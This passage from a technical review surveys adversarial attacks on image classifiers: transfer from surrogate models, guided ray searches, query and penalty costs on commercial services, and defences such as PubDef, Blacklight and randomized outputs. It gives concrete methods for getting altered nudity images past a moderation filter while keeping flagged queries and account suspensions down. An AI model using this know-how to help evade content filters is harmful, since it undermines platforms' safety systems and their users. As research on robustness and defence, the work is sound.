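For comparison, they repeated the test with ordinary ImageNet networks as surrogates, so the surrogates and victims shared all their data and classes. The table gives the average fall in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points. All three groups of surrogates include MobileNet-V3 and DenseNet-121.

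| Other surrogates | 14 classes, new data | 25 classes, new data | 1,000 classes, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Sharing everything with the victim adds 4 to 14 points compared with using 25-class surrogates trained on new data. These figures support Jalwana and colleagues' conclusion that prior knowledge inflates estimates of transfer. But an attacker who has never seen the victim's training images can still lower the victim's accuracy by more than 50 points.

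We can't tell how much of the 4 to 14 points comes from shared images, because the surrogates in the last column also have 40 times as many classes. The number of classes matters by itself. With new data and the three networks in the first row, two-class surrogates lowered accuracy by 33.6 points, compared with 53.9 for 25 classes. In the last row, though, going from 14 to 25 classes made the attack slightly worse. Jalwana and colleagues had collected pictures for all 1,000 classes, so they could have separated the two effects by training 1,000-class surrogates on new data.

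They also attacked in the other direction, using ImageNet surrogates against their own small classifiers. Accuracy fell by an average of 31 points for two-class victims and 50 points for 25-class victims, and they conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust. This argument is weak because two-class models have less accuracy to lose. Random guessing is right half the time on a balanced two-class test, so accuracy can fall only from about 92% to 50% before the model is no better than chance. With 25 classes, it can fall from about 82% to 4%. The two-class models lost a slightly larger share of their accuracy above chance.

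The evidence covers universal perturbations tested on images from only six classes, including tanks, gorillas and koalas. It concerns replay, so we can only guess how classes missing from the surrogate would affect a search. In an untargeted ray search, the attacker differentiates the surrogate's margin for the original image's class. If the surrogate lacks that class, the attacker could use the class the surrogate assigns to the image instead, but the gradient might then point away from the wrong class.

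An attacker can also query the victim to make a surrogate more like it. Suya and colleagues treat this as one of the main ways to combine surrogates with queries. Jalwana and colleagues altered pictures until the victim's label changed, then trained surrogates on pictures from both sides of the boundary. With 10,000 such pictures per class, this improved on pure transfer by 5.1%. Using simple blends of two pictures instead gave a 3.5% improvement and took 100,000 pictures per class. These gains are small for so many queries, but the attacker can reuse the improved surrogate on any number of images.

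### Robust surrogates

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that an adversarially trained network is usually a better surrogate than a normally trained one, even though perturbations that fool it are harder to find.

Researchers adversarially trained 36 image classifiers and obtained ordinary versions of the same architectures. They then used four smaller architectures as surrogates to attack eight larger ones, with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of both the surrogates and the victims. The attack, MIG, averages the surrogate's gradients over copies of the image that range from black to full brightness. They perturbed 2,000 ImageNet images within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and did not query the victims while making the perturbations.

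The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the altered images, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates work better against both ordinary and robust victims, but the difference is much larger against robust ones. The larger robust networks classify roughly 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks using ordinary surrogates remove only a modest part of that accuracy, while attacks using robust surrogates remove most of it.

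Robust surrogates also had an advantage when the surrogate was a transformer and the victim a convolutional network, or the reverse. Among ordinary networks, the best pairs had similar architectures, such as DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and DenseNet-201 as the victim. Awad and colleagues therefore recommend robust surrogates to attackers who don't know the victim's architecture.

They suggest that robust networks rely on features that many models share. They mapped which pixels influenced how DenseNet-121 classified a picture of an ostrich. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should affect more models than one that disrupts a particular texture. This explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures aren't enough to confirm it.

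Awad and colleagues trained the robust victims with a perturbation budget of 2/255 but attacked them with a budget of 16/255. Even at 5/255, an attacker with full access to any of the 36 robust networks could reduce that network's accuracy to below 13%. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training fails against transfer attacks at the budgets it is meant for. At 4/255, BASES failed most of the time against the most robust models that Djilani and colleagues tested, even with robust surrogates.

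### Robust victims in a guided search

Adversarial training can stop a replayed perturbation even if the surrogate's direction is perfect. In the earlier example of an image with two values, the victim gives a wrong label once the values add up to 10. The perturbation (6, 6) brings the sum to 12, so it works. If adversarial training moves the boundary to where the values add up to 20, the same perturbation fails. But the direction (1, 1) is still the best one, and an attacker who continues along it reaches the boundary at a distance of 14.1 instead of 7.1.

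An attacker who searches can still use that direction. If the budget is below 14.1, the search also fails, because no adversarial example exists within the budget. In this simple case, adversarial training increases the size of the smallest adversarial change without making the surrogate less useful for finding it.

In practice, adversarial training also changes which directions are best. In the experiment by Awad and colleagues, attacks on the same robust victims with the same budget reduced accuracy to 48.1% when the surrogates were ordinary and 13.2% when they were robust. The distance to the victims' boundaries was the same, so the ordinary surrogates must have produced worse directions. An attacker using Prior-OPT with an ordinary surrogate against a robust victim would probably measure shallow slopes and rely mostly on random directions.

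Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by using robust surrogates against robust victims. On ImageNet, the victims were ResNet-50 networks trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation. The surrogates were also adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, but with a different perturbation budget or norm. Of the attacks they compared against robust victims, Prior-OPT with two such surrogates performed best on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

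Xu and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They attacked victims defended by either standard adversarial training or MIMIR, which they describe as the state of the art on RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust models. They report that their ray searches did best against both defences.

Both experiments show that a guided search can still outperform other attacks when the victim is robust. They don't show what an ordinary surrogate would have contributed, and in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the surrogates were about as similar to the victims as an attacker could hope for. It is also unclear whether a robust surrogate would guide a search against an ordinary victim better than an ordinary surrogate does. Awad and colleagues' replay results suggest that it might, but a perturbation can transfer well at 16/255 even if its surrogate's gradient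 isn't well aligned with the victim's at every step of a search.

### Defences against public surrogates

PubDef, published in 2024, defends against attackers who download a public model and transfer perturbations from it. The defender trains the victim to resist transfer from such models. This directly threatens replay, because an attacker who uses one of those models, or a closely related one, would be sending the kind of perturbed input the victim has learned to classify correctly.

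A ray search is harder to stop this way because the attacker measures distances on the victim itself. If the training has pushed the victim's boundary outwards along the directions that public models suggest, the attacker would notice this from the measured slopes and could fall back on random directions, which don't depend on public models.

At 20 queries per binary search, two useless surrogates would waste a little over a fifth of the attacker's queries. They might do more harm by leading the search to a poor ray early, as ResNet-50 may have done in the attacks on ViT.

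Running Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT against the same network with and without PubDef would measure the defence's effect on a search. If the defence only makes public surrogates misleading, Prior-OPT should lose its lead while Sign-OPT does as well as before. If Sign-OPT also ends with larger distortions, the defence has moved the boundary in directions not derived from the public models.

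## What queries cost on a deployed service

The expense and difficulty of attacking a deployed service depend on more than the number of queries. The operator may charge for each image, limit how many an account can send per day, or suspend accounts that submit forbidden material. The service may also resize or crop images before classifying them, and it may return different results for the same image on different calls.

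### Fees and daily limits

Prices vary between services and change often, so the table uses an illustrative $1 per 1,000 images, which is not a real provider's price. For a daily limit, it uses the 2,400 posts per account that the social network X allowed, as cited in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). The table applies both figures to query counts from earlier sections.

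| Attack on one image | Queries | Fee | Time at 2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a list of 50 perturbations | 50 | $0.05 | 30 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 1,000 | $1 | 10 hours |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 20,000 | $20 | 8 days |
| Boundary Attack, run to convergence | 1.2 million | $1,200 | 16 months |
| Label-only attack from 2018, targeted | 2.7 million | $2,700 | 3 years |

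The fee for replaying perturbations doesn't include the cost of computing them. With 20 surrogates, Cai and colleagues needed about 18 seconds on a graphics card to compute each perturbation. If a similar card rents for 50 cents an hour, 50 perturbations cost about 12 cents to compute and 5 cents to send. The total is still less than a hundredth of the fee for 20,000 queries.

These fees are small for a single image, but they add up in research. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the few earlier hard-label attacks tested on commercial systems used only three to five images because of the cost.

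### When flagged queries cost more

Suppose the victim is a filter that blocks nudity on a social network, and the attacker wants to get a slightly altered version of a blocked picture through it. The filter flags each upload in which it still detects nudity, and repeated flags can get the account suspended. Uploads that the filter accepts have almost no consequences.

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of query separately:

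cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of being flagged. They measured both counts for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, treating the image's original class as the forbidden one. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged |
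|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

The filter flags at least half of the queries from hard-label attackers because they work at the decision boundary, where about half of all nearby points are on the forbidden side. Attackers who can see the model's scores would have a larger share flagged, because they usually start from the original image, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds.

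A binary search along a line divided into 1,000 steps takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about five of them. The attacker could instead start at the accepted end and move one step at a time towards the original, stopping at the first flag. This line search takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag, then go back one large step and continue in small steps until the second. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

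Debenedetti and colleagues built line searches into several attacks. They couldn't do the same for the single queries that HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use to estimate a direction, because about half of those queries are flagged whatever their order. Their version of HopSkipJump instead uses OPT's full distance measurements, because a line search gets each measurement with only one flagged query.

The next table combines their measurements with the changes they report for each version. Accepted queries are the total minus the flagged ones, so these figures are approximate.

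| Attack | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 | 84 |
| RayS with line search | 103 | 290 |
| RayS with two-stage line search | 138 | 77 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 800 |
| HopSkipJump with line search | 610 | 1.1 million |

Both RayS versions stop a line search early once the new distance is clearly shorter than the old one. The two-stage version needs fewer queries of both kinds than the original, so it costs less whatever the price of each kind. The full line search is worthwhile if a flag adds even half the cost of an ordinary query.

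The line search is much harder to justify for HopSkipJump. It avoids about 340 flags but adds more than a million accepted queries, so it saves money only if a flag costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and X that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, a range that includes the break-even point. They conclude that ℓ2 attacks on real filters may not be worth their cost.

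They also tested RayS on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. To reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The version with line searches needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. At the time, Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under that rule, the original attack would get about 25 accounts restricted, and the version with line searches about 12. The changes to the pictures were noticeable, and four times as large as the 8/255 that RayS reached on ResNet-50.

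In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object that these attacks treat accepted queries as free. In their example, an attacker on X sends a million accepted queries and 100 flagged ones. The flags would use up about 10 accounts, while the accepted queries would use up about 400 because of the daily posting limit. This assumes that the attacker opens a new account instead of waiting for the limit to reset, and that there are 10,000 accepted queries per flag. The figures for HopSkipJump with line search suggest about 1,900 per flag, but the accepted queries would still use up more accounts than the flags.

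The alternative is to choose each test point according to the two costs. Suppose a flagged query costs 9 and an accepted one costs 1. A query at the midpoint of the search interval has an even chance of being flagged, so it costs 5 on average and halves the interval. A query a tenth of the way from the accepted end has a 10% chance of being flagged, so it costs 1.8 on average. It narrows the interval by the equivalent of only 0.47 halvings on average, but the cost per halving is 3.8 instead of 5.

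The saving grows with the difference in cost between flagged and other queries. When flagged queries cost 1,000 times as much, Salmani and colleagues found that an ordinary binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as theirs. To estimate a direction, they also shift the random points towards the accepted side and give more weight to the rarer flagged answers. They report improvements of up to 40% over earlier attacks in some settings.

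Debenedetti and colleagues consider transfer attacks perfectly stealthy because the attacker sends nothing before the final attempt. That is true only if the first attempt works, since the filter flags every failure. When BASES, the search over mixtures of surrogates, ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, its successful attacks took about 1.2 queries on average. With a filter in place, that would mean about 0.2 flags per success, compared with 103 for the best version of RayS. The two attacks were tested on different victims, and those used for BASES closely resembled its surrogates, so the real gap is probably smaller.

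### Resizing, cropping and rounding

Many deployed services shrink or crop images before classifying them. A hard-label attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries on changes that never reach the network. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini study this problem in *Preprocessors Matter!* (2022).

Suppose the attacker sends images of 448 by 448 pixels, and the service averages each two-by-two block of pixels to reduce them to 224 by 224. If the attacker brightens one pixel in a block and darkens another by the same amount, the average stays the same, and so does the network's input. Three-quarters of the independent ways to change the image therefore have no effect.

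Quadrupling the number of pixel values halves the alignment of each gradient estimate, according to the formula for Sign-OPT's accuracy. To make up for this, an attacker who doesn't know how the service shrinks images needs 800 random directions per estimate instead of 200, and so four times as many queries. Smooth noise wastes fewer queries because neighbouring pixels change together, so most of the pattern remains when shrinking averages them.

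Cropping hinders an attacker less. If the service keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, it discards 23% of the pixels. An attacker who changes the whole image then needs about 1.3 times as many random directions as one who changes only the pixels the service keeps.

Rounding to whole brightness steps can be worse than either, because HopSkipJump's test points are so close together that many of them would become the same image. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that, for this reason, many hard-label attacks need substantial changes before they work on a real service.

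Debenedetti and colleagues set the precision of RayS to one full brightness step for the commercial detector. At that precision, an attacker can't tell whether a sign flip has helped unless it shortens the distance by at least one step. They think this is why the detector was so much harder to fool than the networks in their other tests.

A replayed perturbation may also lose strength when the service resizes the image. But the attacker doesn't have to measure tiny differences in distance, so a failed attempt wastes only one query.

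### Tests on commercial services

Cai and colleagues tested BASES on Google Cloud Vision with 100 images that the service had labelled correctly. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 12 brightness steps. The attack changed the top label for 91% of the images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. If that average leaves out failures and each failure took the full 50 queries, the average over all 100 images is about 7.

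The service returned ranked labels with scores that could guide the choice of surrogate weights, so this isn't evidence about hard-label attacks. The test for success was also generous. A general tagging service can correctly label a picture of a cat "cat", "whiskers" and "mammal", and an attack that only swaps the first two labels counts as a success even though the service has not made a mistake.

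*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* provides evidence closer to the hard-label setting. Its method, DPAttack, uses only the top label and no surrogate. The paper reports untargeted attacks on four image-labelling services, using random images from ImageNet's validation set. Because of the cost of the calls, it compares DPAttack only with ADBA, the strongest rival in its earlier tests.

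The table shows success rates, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses a block size for each image.

| Service | ADBA, budget 0.05 | DPAttack, budget 0.05 | ADBA, budget 0.1 | DPAttack, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 99% (70) | 100% (16) |
| Google | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 68% (26) | 100% (16) |
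| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 56% (35) | 97% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 80% (27) | 99% (16) |

These services seem easier to fool than an ordinary research network. On ResNet-50, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries and needed up to 3,000 queries to succeed on all of them. The services may be less robust, but changing the top label is also a weaker result when an image has several correct labels.

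The smaller budget is about 13 brightness steps, close to the 12 that Cai and colleagues allowed on Google's service. BASES averaged 2.9 queries there using surrogates and scores, while DPAttack averaged 19 using neither. The tests used different images and were run years apart, and Google may have changed its model in between. If the results are comparable, surrogates and scores together saved about 16 queries per success, worth less than two cents at $1 per 1,000 images. The saving matters more if the service penalises flagged queries or monitors similar ones.

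None of these tests was targeted, so they don't show whether the much larger savings that replay seems to offer in targeted attacks carry over to commercial services.

### Comparing successive queries

A search sends the service many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users seldom do. Blacklight, a monitor from 2022, detects this pattern by turning each query into many short codes, called hashes, and comparing them with those of earlier queries. Slightly altered copies of one photograph share many hashes, while unrelated photographs share few or none. Blacklight flags a query as part of an attack if the number of matches exceeds a threshold.

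A defender who lowers the threshold catches searches sooner, but may also flag people who upload several edits of the same holiday picture. Raising it reduces these false alarms but gives an attacker more time.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports a test of several attacks on a vision transformer protected by the monitor Blacklight, with at most 100 queries per image. Blacklight detected ADBA after an average of 2 queries, RayS after 5 and HopSkipJump after 9. It detected all three on every image, and none of them succeeded.

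Attacks that need few queries are harder to catch in time. With a fixed block size and no attempt to evade the Blacklight monitor, DPAttack fooled the network on 22% of images, and Blacklight detected the attack on the other 78%. Successful attacks took 11 queries on average, while Blacklight needed about 16 to detect an attack.

Replay can leave even fewer similar queries to compare. If an attacker tries one finished perturbation on each of 100 unrelated photographs, no two queries show the same picture. If the attacker instead tries 50 perturbations on one photograph, the queries are all slight variations of the same image, as they are in a search. The advantage therefore depends on succeeding within the first few attempts.

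Line searches that avoid flags replace a few hundred flagged queries with many more accepted ones, nearly all of them variations on a single picture. Debenedetti and colleagues' measure of stealth leaves out monitors like Blacklight, which compare queries. A service that both penalises flags and compares queries would make a line search difficult whether or not it avoided flags.

Published attacks have evaded monitors of this kind, so operators can't rely on them alone.

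### Answers that vary

A defender can also add random noise to the image or the output, so that inputs near the decision boundary get different labels on different calls. This interferes with binary search, because after one wrong answer the search continues in the half that doesn't contain the boundary. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all the answers in a ten-query search are correct only about 60% of the time.

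The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. With three calls per point, the error rate falls to about 0.7% and the chance of a correct search rises to 93%, but the search takes three times as many queries.

Wrong answers also weaken direction estimates. If each sign is wrong with probability e, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many signs for an equally accurate estimate. That is about 1.2 times as many at a 5% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%. Errors are most common close to the boundary, where hard-label attackers send most of their queries. Ordinary users' pictures are usually further away, so the noise affects them less.

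A finished perturbation that takes the image well past the boundary gets the same wrong label on almost every call. Large changes can also produce consistent wrong labels during a search. Against a ResNet-18 protected by random noise, DPAttack succeeded on every image, using an average of 29 queries with one form of the defence and 20 with another. But the average ℓ2 distances were 28 and 29, more than twice the usual budget of 12.3, so these results don't show how well the noise protects against small changes.
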